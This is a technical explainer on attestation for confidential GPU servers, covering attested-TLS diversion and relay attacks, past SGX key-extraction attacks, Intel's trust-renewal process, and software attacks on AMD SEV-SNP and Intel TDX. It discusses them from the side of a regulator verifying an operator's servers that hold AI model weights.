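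The draft from Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia defines a common format for such results, for TDX VMs with Nvidia GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It sets a higher standard than Intel's workflow. Before releasing a secret, the recipient is supposed to know that the CPU, the VM and the GPUs are cryptographically bound to each other, so that nobody can substitute one of them. The format has an optional field for this, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown", but the draft doesn't say how a verifier should establish the answer. A "true" therefore means only that the service issuing the result was satisfied, and the recipient would have to ask what the service checked.

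The draft's guarantee also assumes that the set of GPUs stays the same after set-up, and the draft requires the platform to block any later addition. It further assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data with each other over connections such as NVLink. Large models normally run on eight GPUs that do share data this way, so a regulator couldn't apply the guarantee to frontier models as the draft stands.

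A verifier that reads only the overall status can also miss known flaws. In the draft's sample result, the server's overall status is "affirming", the format's term for a pass. Yet the CPU section gives the patch level as "OutOfDate" and lists two Intel security advisories. The GPU section lists two components for which the verifier found no reference values, but the GPU still passes. The sample only illustrates the format, so it doesn't show how a real service would treat such a server, but it does show that a pass doesn't rule out known flaws.

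Confidential.ai, a company selling confidential computing software, has published a third design for clusters of servers. In *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), the GPU's evidence goes into a combined report for each server. A central service, which has itself passed attestation, checks that evidence together with the CPU's measurement. *C8s* describes the CPU as the "attestation trust anchor" and assumes that the company housing the hardware will not attack it physically. An inspector checking that company cannot assume this.

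### When the evidence comes from another server

The verifier also has to know that the evidence comes from the machine at the other end of its network connection. Many systems check this with attested TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic, and it normally uses a certificate that names the website. In attested TLS the server also supplies attestation evidence, so the client (here the verifier) learns what software the server is running. In 2026 researchers published two separate sets of attacks on this method.

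*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's RA-TLS, which creates the evidence before the connection begins, and a draft internet standard that requests it during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. Both designs send the evidence in place of the usual certificate, so the client checks what software the server runs but not which server it is. In what the paper calls a diversion attack, an attacker can redirect the connection to any server in the world that runs the same software in a TEE.

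Diverting a client to another server endangers its data only if that server's TEE is broken. If the TEE is intact, the client is only misled about which machine it has reached. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura warn that a single compromised TEE anywhere could be used to break the security of all attested TLS connections. Earlier slides by Sardar (2025) include diversion within one data centre, which would suit a dishonest operator. All 1,250 servers in the example run the same approved software, so the operator could break one on a workbench and send every connection there. As with a stolen key, the verifier would notice only if it compared the chip identifiers in the reports.

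To rule this out, the verifier needs a list of the genuine identifiers. Participants in internet standards discussions have asked how a verifier would get one. An inspector could record the identifiers during a visit. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes adding proof of which organisation owns the machine.

In a relay attack, the evidence comes from the intended server but the client's encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine. The attacker opens its own connection to the genuine server, passes that server's evidence to the client, and can read the traffic on both sides. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet tested whether seven ways of binding evidence to a connection would prevent this. In each, the VM puts a particular value into the data field of its report during the handshake:

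- the client's random number from the TLS handshake
- a separate random number that the client sends for attestation
- an early exporter, a value calculated at an early stage of the handshake
- the server's public key
- the attestation number combined with the early exporter, with the public key, or with both

The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They started from a version that already resisted diversion, so any attack they found would be a new problem. ProVerif found attacks on all seven methods. The model covers connections in which only the server authenticates itself and the two sides share no key in advance, and the researchers make no claims about other configurations.

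The attacks assume that the server's temporary private key for the connection has leaked. An attacker who can read that key from the VM's memory can probably read the customer's data there too, which is the main reason to doubt how much the attacks add to what an attacker could already do. But a key can leak in other ways. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues point out that faulty random number generation can make a key predictable, and cite a flaw that made AMD's Zen 5 processors sometimes return insufficiently random values while signalling success. They don't claim that this flaw affected any attested TLS product.

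Several products used the vulnerable methods. One is Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties compute jointly in confidential VMs. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both SEV-SNP and TDX. Cocos AI acknowledges the finding in *TLS and TEEs*, which also names Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the attack, according to the abstract of Sardar's talk *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*.

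The Cocos AI flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, above the 5.9 for Fabricked. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues take such comparisons as a sign that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But the scores are a poor guide for a verifier who distrusts the operator, because the scoring system gives lower scores to attacks that need administrator rights or physical access, and the operator has both.

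The vendors' responses have varied. In July 2026 the consortium's prototype was archived and the draft standard's authors withdrew it. Privasys, another vendor, switched to a different method in early September. By the researchers' account, Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable that month. Their list of 14 published advisories calls for some caution, because they found most of the flaws themselves and the entries cover different kinds of mistake. One concerns Cocos AI software that could accept an AMD report with an empty data field, an error in the checking code that would undermine any binding method.

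The main fix is to attest after the handshake, when the VM can include a value derived from the connection's final keys in its report. The researchers now recommend this to all developers, although their own proposal for it is still undergoing formal analysis. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a tool that ties attestation to the current connection without changes to applications or certificates. The tool keeps the ordinary check of the server's identity, which a client also needs to guard against diversion. The tests used a confidential VM on a Hygon processor, so they don't show how well the tool would work on Intel or AMD hardware.

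Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objects to the alarm over these attacks. Writing for Anjuna, which sells a confidential computing product, he argues that the flaw lies in one way of binding attestation to a connection and not in the hardware. He recommends attesting a VM before giving it anything sensitive. He is right that the attacks don't break a CPU's or GPU's keys, and a verifier can avoid them by choosing a better protocol. Until it does, a genuine report may describe the wrong server.

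### What each check proves

The table assumes that the verifier carries out every check correctly.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random number in each report | The signer produced the report after the verifier asked | Which machine answered, and what the server does afterwards |
| CPU report's signature and certificates | A key that Intel or AMD certified signed the report | Whether an attacker has stolen the key, or has deceived the hardware as Fabricked did |
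| CPU patch level | The firmware includes the fixes on the maker's current list | Flaws with no fix, including physical attacks that the makers exclude |
| VM measurement and debug setting | The VM started the approved software, with debug mode off | Security holes in that software, and changes after it started |
| GPU report's signature, certificates and revocation status | A genuine Nvidia GPU signed the report, and Nvidia has not revoked its certificate | Which VM and CPU the GPU serves |
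| GPU firmware and settings | The GPU is in confidential mode with firmware that Nvidia approved | Which programs and data the VM sends to the GPU |
| Hash of the GPU reports inside the CPU report | Software in the VM vouched for these GPUs | Whether the GPUs are attached to the server, if an attacker has broken the CPU's protection |
| Value from the connection's final keys inside the CPU report | The connection ends in the VM that produced the report | Which server it is, and where |
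| Chip identifiers compared with an inspector's list | The reports name different machines that the inspector recorded | Servers the operator never declared, and keys stolen from listed machines |

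## Foreshadow, Plundervolt and how trust is renewed after a break

Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly extracted attestation keys from Intel processors. Each time, Intel has had to give verifiers a way to tell repaired machines from vulnerable ones. It patches the processor, issues new keys or certificates, and has verifiers reject the old ones. This procedure is called trust renewal, though vendors call it TCB recovery. Intel's current guidance, *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, applies it to both SGX and TDX. The attacks in this section targeted SGX enclaves, but they also matter for GPU servers because an SGX enclave signs every TDX quote.

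### Foreshadow

A modern processor runs some instructions before it has finished checking whether they are allowed, and discards their results if the check fails. This is called speculative execution. Defuse Security's risk analysis of SGX explains how an attacker can still learn a forbidden value. While the processor works ahead, the attacker's code can use the value to choose which memory location to read. The processor cancels the read, but a copy of that location's contents stays in the cache, a small store of recently used data. Reading from the cache is faster than reading from main memory, so the attacker can time a series of reads, find the fast one and work out the value.

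*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) used this method to read data inside enclaves. SGX encrypts an enclave's data in main memory, but the data is plaintext in the cache. A flaw in Intel's processors let speculative instructions use that plaintext even though the access check would fail. The attack needed only software running on the machine.

Earlier attacks on SGX had relied on weaknesses in the victim's program, which its developer could fix. Foreshadow worked on any enclave. *SoK: SGX.Fail*, a survey of SGX attacks and repairs by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, explains that the operating system could bring chosen enclave data into the cache without running the enclave, by using the normal mechanism for moving pages in and out of protected memory. Developers could therefore do nothing to prevent it.

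The quoting enclave, which holds the attestation key, was as exposed as any other enclave. Stealing the key from one machine harmed every verifier because SGX then signed quotes with a group signature called EPID, which proves that some genuine Intel chip signed a quote without revealing which one. In EPID's most private mode, even Intel could not tell whether two signatures came from the same chip, so a verifier that received forged quotes could not identify the machine whose key had leaked.

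Van Schaik and colleagues demonstrated this on a commercial product years after Intel had fixed Foreshadow. PowerDVD, a program that plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs, used an enclave to hide the disc keys from the PC's owner. The researchers extracted the attestation key from an unpatched PC, ran PowerDVD's enclave outside SGX and used the key to sign a false report that it was running inside. The server that issues the disc keys accepted the report and sent the keys. The attack worked because PowerDVD accepted machines whose attestation showed that they were out of date.

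The researchers reported Foreshadow to Intel in January 2018. Intel's security team then found two more variants, which affected operating systems and hypervisors, according to Security Boulevard's *New Foreshadow Vulnerabilities Defeat Memory Defenses on Intel CPUs* (2018). These variants could let one virtual machine read another's memory, as Piessens, Silberstein and colleagues describe. The microcode fix came in the second quarter of 2018 and the public disclosure on August 14, according to Van Schaik and colleagues.

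The fix clears the relevant cache when the processor leaves an enclave. It also requires the operator to turn off Hyper-Threading, which lets two programs share one processor core. Attestation shows the verifier whether Hyper-Threading is on.

### Plundervolt

Foreshadow stole secrets from enclaves that were computing correctly. Plundervolt made them compute incorrectly.

A processor's power consumption rises with its clock frequency and with the square of its voltage. At the same frequency, a 10% cut in voltage saves about 19% of the power. Manufacturers therefore keep the voltage close to the minimum the chip needs to work. If the voltage falls too low, signals may not pass through the circuits before the next clock tick, and some results come out wrong. Intel's Core processors had an undocumented control that let the operating system lower the voltage.

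In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues used this control to lower the voltage briefly while an enclave was running. Multiplications sometimes came out wrong, though additions and subtractions did not. In one test, an enclave repeated the same multiplication until the answer changed, which should never happen. At the lower voltage it did change, typically by a single bit. SGX's memory protection did not help, because the error arose inside the processor before the result reached memory.

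An attacker can use such errors to steal a key by comparing the correct and faulty results of the same encryption, ruling out candidate keys until only the right one remains. The researchers needed very little computation to recover full keys for RSA and AES, two widely used encryption methods, from Intel's own code running in an enclave. They also showed that a wrong multiplication could make a bug-free program use the wrong memory address, including one outside the enclave.

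Plundervolt required administrator-level control of the software but no physical access. All nine SGX processors the researchers tested were vulnerable. They described the attack as the first practical one to directly break SGX's integrity guarantee, which is meant to prevent outsiders from altering a computation.

Researchers reported Plundervolt to Intel on June 7, 2019. According to The Hacker News (2019), Intel released its fix that December, together with fixes for 13 other flaws. The fix combines an update to the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer), which disables the voltage control, with a microcode update that includes the control's status in the attestation evidence. A processor that starts with the control enabled derives different attestation keys from one that starts with it disabled. Intel lists the attestation result as "ConfigurationNeeded" if the control is still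 available.

The second part matters to a verifier because the operator controls the BIOS settings. Without it, a dishonest operator could install the update, turn the voltage control back on and still pass. A verifier that treats "ConfigurationNeeded" as a pass loses this protection.

Murdock and colleagues doubted that the fix addressed the root cause. They warned that attackers might find other ways to induce faults from software, and that someone with physical access could send false instructions to the chip that supplies the processor's voltage. VoltPillager (2021) demonstrated the physical attack. Intel's SGX threat model excludes such attacks, according to van Schaik and colleagues, and Intel issued no microcode update for VoltPillager.

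### SGAxe, ÆPIC Leak and Downfall

*SGAxe* (2020) recovered an attestation key and used it to pass off fake enclaves as genuine. It built on CacheOut, an attack that moved data from the cache into buffers inside the processor, where the attacker could read it. Van Schaik and colleagues found that Intel publicly released a fix three months after first acknowledging the flaw. Microsoft's update for Windows arrived on August 31, 2020, 83 days after the disclosure date they use.

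ÆPIC Leak (2022) exploited a flaw in the part of the processor that handles interrupts, which let privileged software read data left over from enclaves. The attack exposed only part of an enclave's memory, but that was enough to recover complete keys, including attestation keys. Intel began rejecting unpatched machines almost a year after the private report, and took longer for popular servers.

Downfall (2023) leaked the contents of vector registers, which processors use for calculations on many numbers at once and for AES encryption. Researchers used it to obtain sealing keys, which enclaves use to encrypt data they save to disk. Downfall affected many of the Xeon processors in cloud data centres and became public after an embargo of nearly 12 months. Most affected generations received microcode updates in the third quarter of 2023, but van Schaik and colleagues list none for Skylake, which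 had reached the end of its support.

Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, argues that this record was predictable. Intel designed SGX for desktop PCs with one user, for uses such as protecting films from copying, and the industry then moved it to clouds where strangers share the same processor cores. That may explain why some of the attacks became more serious in clouds, but it explains less about governance, where the adversary is the machine's operator. The PC's owner was also the adversary when PowerDVD used SGX to protect films, which is the kind of use SGX was built for, and that protection failed too.

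### Trust renewal step by step

Intel planned for such failures before Foreshadow. Slides by Anati (2016), *TEE - More than just a secure container*, explain how a processor can prove that it has received a fix. Each updatable part of the trusted system has a security version number, which Intel raises whenever it fixes a security flaw. As on AMD's chips, the processor derives its keys from these numbers and a root secret in the silicon, using a calculation that nobody can practically reverse. A patched processor can compute the older keys, which it needs to read data saved before the update, but neither an unpatched processor nor a thief who has only an old key can compute the newer ones.

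Renewing trust depends on the root secret staying secret. Unmitigated Risk's timeline records that on March 31, 2026, a researcher named Ermolov extracted a root-level SGX key from Intel's Gemini Lake, which isn't among the server processors Nvidia supports. Intel can't replace that key with an update because the key is fixed in the hardware.

A renewal involves several parties in turn:

1. Intel writes the microcode update, usually while the researchers keep the flaw confidential. This took about six months for Plundervolt and eight for ÆPIC Leak. Every affected machine still passes attestation during this time.
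2. The server's manufacturer puts the microcode into a BIOS update, tests it and publishes it. Some products wait months, and some may never get it.
3. The operator installs the update and restarts the server. The processor then reports a higher patch level and derives new keys. An operator who wants to cheat has every reason to skip this step.
4. Intel issues certificates for the new keys and publishes a new list of patch levels that marks the old ones as out of date. Intel chooses the date, and it may delay to give operators time to update.
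5. The verifier downloads the new list and rejects reports with an old patch level. The delay here depends on the verifier's settings and policy.

Only the fifth step protects the verifier. Installing the patch protects an honest operator's machines, but someone with a stolen key can keep using it until verifiers stop accepting the old patch level.

The second step exists because SGX doesn't trust the operating system. On the older platforms that van Schaik and colleagues studied, the processor derived its keys before the operating system started. Microcode that the operating system loaded later might fix the flaw, but it couldn't raise the patch level, so the machine still failed attestation. Intel has since introduced a way for the operating system to both fix the flaw and raise the patch level on newer platforms.

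A failed check therefore doesn't prove that an operator has left a machine unpatched, and a verifier that treats every failure as cheating could accuse honest operators. *TCB_OUT_OF_DATE despite TCB recovery*, a post by CLauverjat on Intel's support forum, describes a Dell server that was still reported as out of date after its owners had applied the renewal procedure, possibly because they had loaded the microcode through the server's operating system, Ubuntu. During a more recent renewal, an Intel service mistakenly required a BIOS update for machines on which an update loaded by the operating system should have been enough, according to Scott_R_Intel in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*.

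The longest delay in the fifth step comes from a default setting. Intel offers "early" and "standard" versions of its patch-level list and has set a 12-month gap between them. A verifier that doesn't choose gets "standard". If the verifier in the earlier example kept the default, it could continue accepting unpatched machines for a year after a stricter verifier started refusing them.

Intel allows grace periods because an immediate change could lock out a large share of users whose machines haven't received the update. That makes sense for a film service with millions of customers. A regulator checking 1,250 servers that belong to one operator gains much less from waiting, and can tell the operator when the patch is due.

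Even a fully patched machine may not get a clean attestation result. Intel's status "SWHardeningNeeded" means the software in the enclave also needs protections against the flaw. Intel says its attestation data doesn't show whether the software has these protections, so the verifier has to check the approved code for them.

Renewal replaces the keys of a whole class of processors. If one key has leaked, Intel can instead revoke its certificate, but only on platforms where each chip has its own. After the TEE.fail attack, its researchers ran a bot that produced fake reports with a genuine Intel key, and Intel added the key to its revocation list. The checking tool supplied with the bot kept accepting the fakes because it used a saved copy of the old list. Intel asked verifiers to make sure their copy dated from after 2 pm Pacific time on November 9, 2025.

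### How long unpatched machines stayed trusted

Van Schaik and colleagues measured the delay in the second step. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers (ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI) and searched the files for Intel's and AMD's microcode. They found about 173,000 microcode updates, of which around 5,300 were the first on a particular product to fix one of six known SGX flaws.

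The median time from public disclosure to a BIOS update was 52 days across the six companies, ranging from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo. By comparison, an earlier study cited by the researchers found that 78.8% of software flaws already had a fix when they became public.

These figures probably understate the problem. They cover only products that eventually received a fix, and they measure when an update became available, not when anyone installed it. The researchers also had to trust the publication dates on the manufacturers' websites, and some manufacturers had removed old updates.

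The study also measured how long all microcode updates, including those unrelated to security, took to appear in a BIOS update. The median was 61 days for Intel and 98 days for AMD. For AMD microcode, Dell took 477 days and Lenovo 1,043, but the researchers suspect that their method exaggerates Lenovo's figure.

They then tested whether machines with a publicly known flaw could still pass. Two months after ÆPIC Leak and a related group of flaws were disclosed, affected machines still had Intel's "trusted" status. The researchers bought one, an HPE server with a Xeon processor, and used it to join the Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private transactions inside SGX enclaves. The network's market value was then about $150 million.

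Every enclave on the network held the same master secret, called the consensus seed. The server registered by the normal procedure, Intel's service confirmed that it was trustworthy, and the other nodes sent it the seed. The researchers then used ÆPIC Leak to extract the seed, which could decrypt every private transaction since the blockchain began. They also extracted the server's attestation key, which they believe would have let them run a fake node without an enclave.

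The damage was limited to privacy because the network didn't rely on enclaves to agree on which transactions had taken place. Someone who stole the seed could read account balances but couldn't create money.

### From private report to refusal: ÆPIC Leak

The dates below come from van Schaik and colleagues and from their project's website, *How Stuff Gets eXposed*.

| Date | Event | Days since the private report |
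|---|---|---|
| December 5, 2021 | ÆPIC Leak's discoverers report the flaw to Intel | 0 |
| August 9, 2022 | The flaw becomes public | 247 |
| October 1, 2022 | The SGX.Fail researchers confirm that it affects the Secret Network and tell its developers | 300 |
| October 4, 2022 | The network stops registering new nodes | 303 |
| November 2, 2022 | The network readmits processor types without the flaw | 332 |
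| November 29, 2022 | Intel's trust renewal takes effect for some platforms | 359 |
| January 2023 | The renewal reaches popular SGX servers and desktops | 392 to 422 |
| March 7, 2023 | Date by which Intel had originally planned to finish | 457 |

A strict verifier that accepts only "trusted" machines would therefore have begun refusing some unpatched machines on November 29, 2022, and popular servers in January 2023. Intel moved the date up from March only after the SGX.Fail researchers contacted it. For at least 112 days after the flaw became public, a strict verifier would have accepted the same vulnerable machines as a careless one. The attack's source code was public during that time.

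The Secret Network could act faster than Intel because it controlled its own admissions. On October 4 it blocked all new nodes by revoking the credential its developers used with Intel's attestation service. Later it readmitted machines selectively, using a field in the reports that indicates the processor type and microcode version. Intel doesn't publish the meaning of this field's values, so the network needed help from Intel and the researchers to interpret them. The project's website suggests that such a network could freeze registration automatically as soon as a new flaw becomes public.

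A verifier could adopt the same rule and refuse to release new secrets to affected processors from the day of a disclosure, even if Intel still listed them as trusted. This would hurt honest operators, who might wait months for a patch.

Intel has also postponed a renewal after announcing it. In 2022, it planned to start enforcing one set of updates on production systems on July 19. After some products developed functional problems, it set a new goal of no later than April 18, 2023. A governance agreement that relies on the maker's list should therefore specify what happens when the maker misses an announced date.

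### What a patch cannot restore

After November 29, an unpatched machine covered by the first stage of the renewal could no longer pass a strict check, so the attack stopped working against new secrets. But the Secret Network's old transactions remained on a public blockchain, where anyone with the seed could derive the keys to decrypt them. The network moved to a new seed, which protected only later transactions. Its developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. That estimate does not account for an attacker who copied the seed to a vulnerable machine without leaving a record on the blockchain, which was possible.

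The same is true of model weights. If a verifier releases a model's decryption key to a server and the operator steals the key, patching the server doesn't make the weights secret again. New keys protect only models the operator hasn't already copied.

Reports signed before the renewal also lose value as evidence. Suppose the 1,250 servers in the earlier example had chips with the ÆPIC Leak flaw, and the verifier checked them once a week. In the 16 weeks between public disclosure and the first stage of renewal, it would have collected 20,000 CPU reports. An operator that had extracted its attestation keys could have forged any of them, and a forged report would carry a valid signature and the patch level that Intel still accepted. Reports from before disclosure are also in doubt, because someone else might have discovered the flaw before the researchers reported it.

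If a verifier stored a report before anyone could have stolen the signing key, a later theft doesn't undermine that copy. A report that the operator produces from its own archive after the flaw is public is much weaker evidence, because a thief can sign an old challenge number as easily as a new one. A verifier should therefore keep its own dated copies and record which processor and patch level produced each one, so that when the next flaw becomes public, it can work out which of its past conclusions relied on affected machines.

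## Software attacks on AMD and Intel confidential virtual machines

The attacks on SGX extracted secrets from enclaves. Nvidia's GPUs work with confidential VMs, which researchers have also broken repeatedly since 2023, often using only control of the host's software. The operator always has that control, so it could run such an attack on all 1,250 servers in the earlier example without sending anyone into the building.

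### The ownership table and the TDX module

SEV-SNP records the owner of each 4 KiB page of memory in a table, so a server with 1 TiB of memory needs about 268 million entries. The table is stored in main memory, and its own entries protect it. Before SEV-SNP starts, the hypervisor can write anything to that part of memory. AMD's security processor therefore has to fill in the first safe version of the table on a machine whose other software the attacker already controls.

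On Intel processors the TDX module does the equivalent work. The hypervisor must go through the module to create a VM, add memory to it or move it to another machine, and the module checks whether the VM's state allows the operation. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's review of the module, done with Intel's help. A separate Intel program called MCHECK first verifies that the host's firmware has configured the machine correctly. The reviewers could not examine MCHECK because they had no access to its source code.

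### Altering a VM while it runs

A processor core keeps recent results in its cache and writes them to main memory later. CacheWarp, which researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, published in 2023, exploited a faulty version of an instruction that discards cached data without saving it. The VM lost some of its latest writes and carried on with the old values. For example, if a login program starts with a variable set to "accepted" and changes it to "refused" after a wrong password, losing that write lets the wrong password work. SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent a VM from reading old values in this way, but the VM got no error.

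According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack let a hostile host break into encrypted VMs and gain higher privileges inside them. In response, AMD released a microcode update and raised the version number in attestation reports, so a verifier that checks this number can reject unpatched processors.

In January 2026 researchers from the same centre published StackWarp. Programs use an area of memory called the stack to record, among other things, where to continue after a subroutine finishes. AMD's cores have a circuit that tracks the top of the stack, and it did not properly separate two threads sharing a core. A hypervisor on one thread could therefore shift the stack position of a VM on the other. The Hacker News reports that a single faulty signature was enough to recover a 2,048-bit RSA private key, and that the attack also bypassed password checks for remote login and administrator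 commands. AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025, with patches for some embedded processors to follow in April 2026. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *StackWarp* that SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees do not hold while core sharing is on.

Heckler (2024) attacked the operating system inside the VM rather than the processor. A hypervisor normally interrupts a VM for events such as the arrival of a network packet, and the VM's operating system runs a short routine in response. Heckler sent unexpected interrupts, and the routines they triggered changed the VM's data. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) lists a related attack, BadAML, which exploits the hardware description that the host gives each VM. This description can contain small programs, but the VM's start-up measurement does not cover it. A hostile host could therefore put code into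 the VM's operating system without changing the measurement.

Both attacks have to be fixed in the VM's own software. Shen and Qin recommend using SEV-SNP's privilege levels, which can isolate the most sensitive parts of a VM from the rest. The CPU's patch level doesn't show whether a VM uses them, so the verifier has to check for such defences when it approves the software.

EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161) is a flaw in how AMD processors verify microcode, which determines how a processor carries out its instructions. The processors should load only microcode that AMD has signed, but Google researchers found that the signature check used weak cryptography, which let a host administrator load their own microcode. AMD disclosed the flaw in 2025. A confidential VM on a processor with altered microcode could start the approved software, pass attestation with the correct measurement and then run on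 cores that did not carry out its instructions correctly. AMD's fix again raised a version number in the attestation report.

### Reading through the encryption

The ownership table stops the host from changing a VM's memory, but on many processors the host can still read that memory in encrypted form. SEV-SNP's encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. A host that watches one address can see when an earlier value returns, and sometimes this is enough to work out the value. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) cites two earlier attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that used such patterns to recover model weights and users' inputs from neural networks running in TEEs.

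The encryption also depends on the address, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses, which limits what an observer can compare. Heracles, published in 2025 by the same three researchers as Fabricked, removed this limit. SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor ask the security processor to move a VM's page and re-encrypt it for its new address. A hostile hypervisor can use such moves to compare a secret value with values it already knows, all encrypted for the same address, until two ciphertexts match.

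Heracles did not let the attacker change the VM, but reading its memory could be enough to defeat the GPU's encryption, because a GPU server's VM holds prompts, weights and the GPU's session keys there. AMD's defense against ciphertext attacks in general is ciphertext hiding, which keeps the host from seeing the encrypted data. Only AMD's more recent processors have this feature, and Milan does not.

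### Taking over the ownership table

Two attacks from the same group at ETH Zurich corrupted the ownership table during set-up. RMPocalypse (2025) exploited a gap in the coordination between the main cores and the security processor, which let the hypervisor influence the table's initial contents. AMD released fixed firmware. Fabricked (2026) used a different method.

An AMD server processor consists of several chips joined by an internal network, the Infinity Fabric, which routes each memory request. Firmware from the motherboard's maker sets some of the routes at start-up and should then lock them. Because SEV-SNP treats this firmware as untrusted, AMD's security processor should confirm that the routes are locked. Schlüter and colleagues found that it never checked. They used modified firmware to leave the routes unlocked and diverted the security processor's writes while it was filling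 in the ownership table. The writes were lost, SEV-SNP started normally, and the table kept the contents that the hypervisor had put there.

The researchers then attacked VMs in two ways. The first used SEV-SNP's debug mode, which, like the one in TDX, opens a VM's memory to the hypervisor and shows up in attestation reports. They therefore switched it on after the VM had passed attestation. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Over 1,006 runs, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, and never more than 21 attempts. The VM could not detect either failed or successful attempts. A verifier that asked for a second report might see the changed setting, but the request has to pass through the hypervisor, which could restore the original data first.

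The second attack produced false attestation reports. The security processor keeps each VM's measurement in a protected page of memory. The researchers started a modified VM, replaced its measurement with one recorded from an approved VM, and requested a report. The security processor signed a report containing the approved measurement. This worked every time, which is why Tom's Hardware reported Fabricked as fully deterministic, with a 100% success rate. The debug attack takes a few tries but also succeeds.

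Fabricked produces a false attestation report signed by the right chip, without stealing the chip's key. A list of chip identifiers would therefore not expose the report, and AMD would have no stolen key to revoke. But without the key, the attacker can't report firmware that the chip isn't running, so a verifier can block the attack by requiring a patch level that includes the fix.

The attack needs control of the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware, but no physical access. Some server makers block firmware they haven't signed, but SEV-SNP doesn't depend on such blocks, and an operator that chooses its own boards can avoid them. The researchers used an ASRock board that accepted their firmware changes.

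Researchers reported the SEV-SNP routing misconfiguration to AMD on August 3, 2025. AMD sent server makers fixed firmware for Turin processors on November 26, Milan on December 2 and Genoa on December 15. It published *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) on April 14, 2026. An attestation report from a machine with the fix should show a SEV-SNP firmware version of at least 29 on Milan, 28 on Genoa or 5 on Turin.

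AMD's description of the flaw mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", which means Turin, but the same bulletin lists fixes for Milan and Genoa. Schlüter and colleagues tested only a Turin processor because they had no suitable board for the older generations. A verifier should treat all three as affected. AMD describes only a loss of integrity, while Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe a possible loss of both confidentiality and integrity. Google's description fits the experiments better, since debug mode exposes everything in the VM. Google had repaired its own machines before it told customers.

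Other flaws near the same mechanism followed. In May, AMD (2026) disclosed two more findings from ETH Zurich. One again let a host change the routes on Milan, Genoa and Turin chips. The other could let a host administrator run their own code on the security processor of a Genoa or Turin chip. AMD scored its severity at 8.5 out of 10, against 5.9 for Fabricked. In June, AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* described how a hypervisor could, with precise timing, make the security processor read outdated data.

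AMD had already fixed all of these flaws in the firmware it sent out in November and December 2025. To confirm the fixes, a verifier has to check two version numbers in the attestation report. The SEV-SNP firmware version shows whether Fabricked is fixed on Genoa, and the version of the bootloader, the program that loads that firmware, shows whether the May findings are fixed. An operator can load new SEV-SNP firmware into a running server without replacing the bootloader, so a verifier that checks only one version could accept a partly patched machine.

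### Extracting the root secret from Milan

In May 2026 Shen and Qin published a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which an AMD Milan processor derives all its attestation keys. The attacks described above all left AMD's signing keys inside the chip. Milan is one of the CPUs that Nvidia supports as a host for the H100.

AMD burns the root secret, a 256-bit number, into fuses on the chip. At start-up, the chip hashes the secret repeatedly. The number of hashes is 255 minus the firmware's security version, which ranges from 0 to 255. Firmware at version 10 receives the result after 245 hashes, and firmware at version 11 after 244. Version 11 can therefore calculate version 10's secret by hashing once more, but version 10 cannot calculate version 11's. The chip repeats this process for each further layer of firmware and for the microcode, then derives the attestation key from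 the last result.

AMD issues a separate certificate for each chip and combination of versions, so a verifier that demands version 11 will reject a signature made with version 10's key. But an attacker who has the root secret can hash from the start of the chain to calculate the key for any version, and could do so for versions that AMD hasn't released yet. They can then sign a report that claims the machine is fully patched and contains any measurement, and the signature will match AMD's genuine certificate for that chip and version. Checking the patch level catches most of the other attacks here, but not this one.

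Shen and Qin combined two weaknesses to get the secret. The first, which they call MilanLaunchy, lets a host run its own code on the security processor by returning the server to old firmware with a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. Milan processors can't reject an old bootloader that AMD once signed, and AMD can't change the code in the chip that loads it. AMD responded by raising the version number, so that anyone who went back to the old firmware could get only the old firmware's keys. Shen and Qin accept that this worked against MilanLaunchy when used by itself.

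They call the second weakness BadFuse. After start-up, the chip blocks software from reading the root secret but not from changing the fuses that store it. The researchers found two independent ways to use this to recover the full secret. Either one also undoes the 2021 repair, because the hashing protects newer keys only while the root secret stays hidden.

The full attack requires administrator control of the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware, which the server's remote management system can provide. Shen and Qin carried it out on an EPYC 7413 and published their code. In 2021, Buhren and colleagues obtained the same kind of secret from processors up to and including Milan by tampering with the chip's voltage, but they had to open the server.

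Each extraction yields the secret of one chip. A verifier that compared chip identifiers would detect an operator that reused one secret for all 1,250 servers, but not one that extracted the secret from every server. The keys that cloud companies load onto AMD's chips are no safer, because the chip's own key protects their delivery.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls MilanLaunchy, the first half of the attack, "a legacy attack that was previously mitigated in 2021" and notes that it doesn't work on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. Shen and Qin quote AMD's reply about BadFuse, dated April 29, 2026, three weeks after they reported it. AMD's internal expert saw no need for action because an attacker first has to use MilanLaunchy, which relies on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed.

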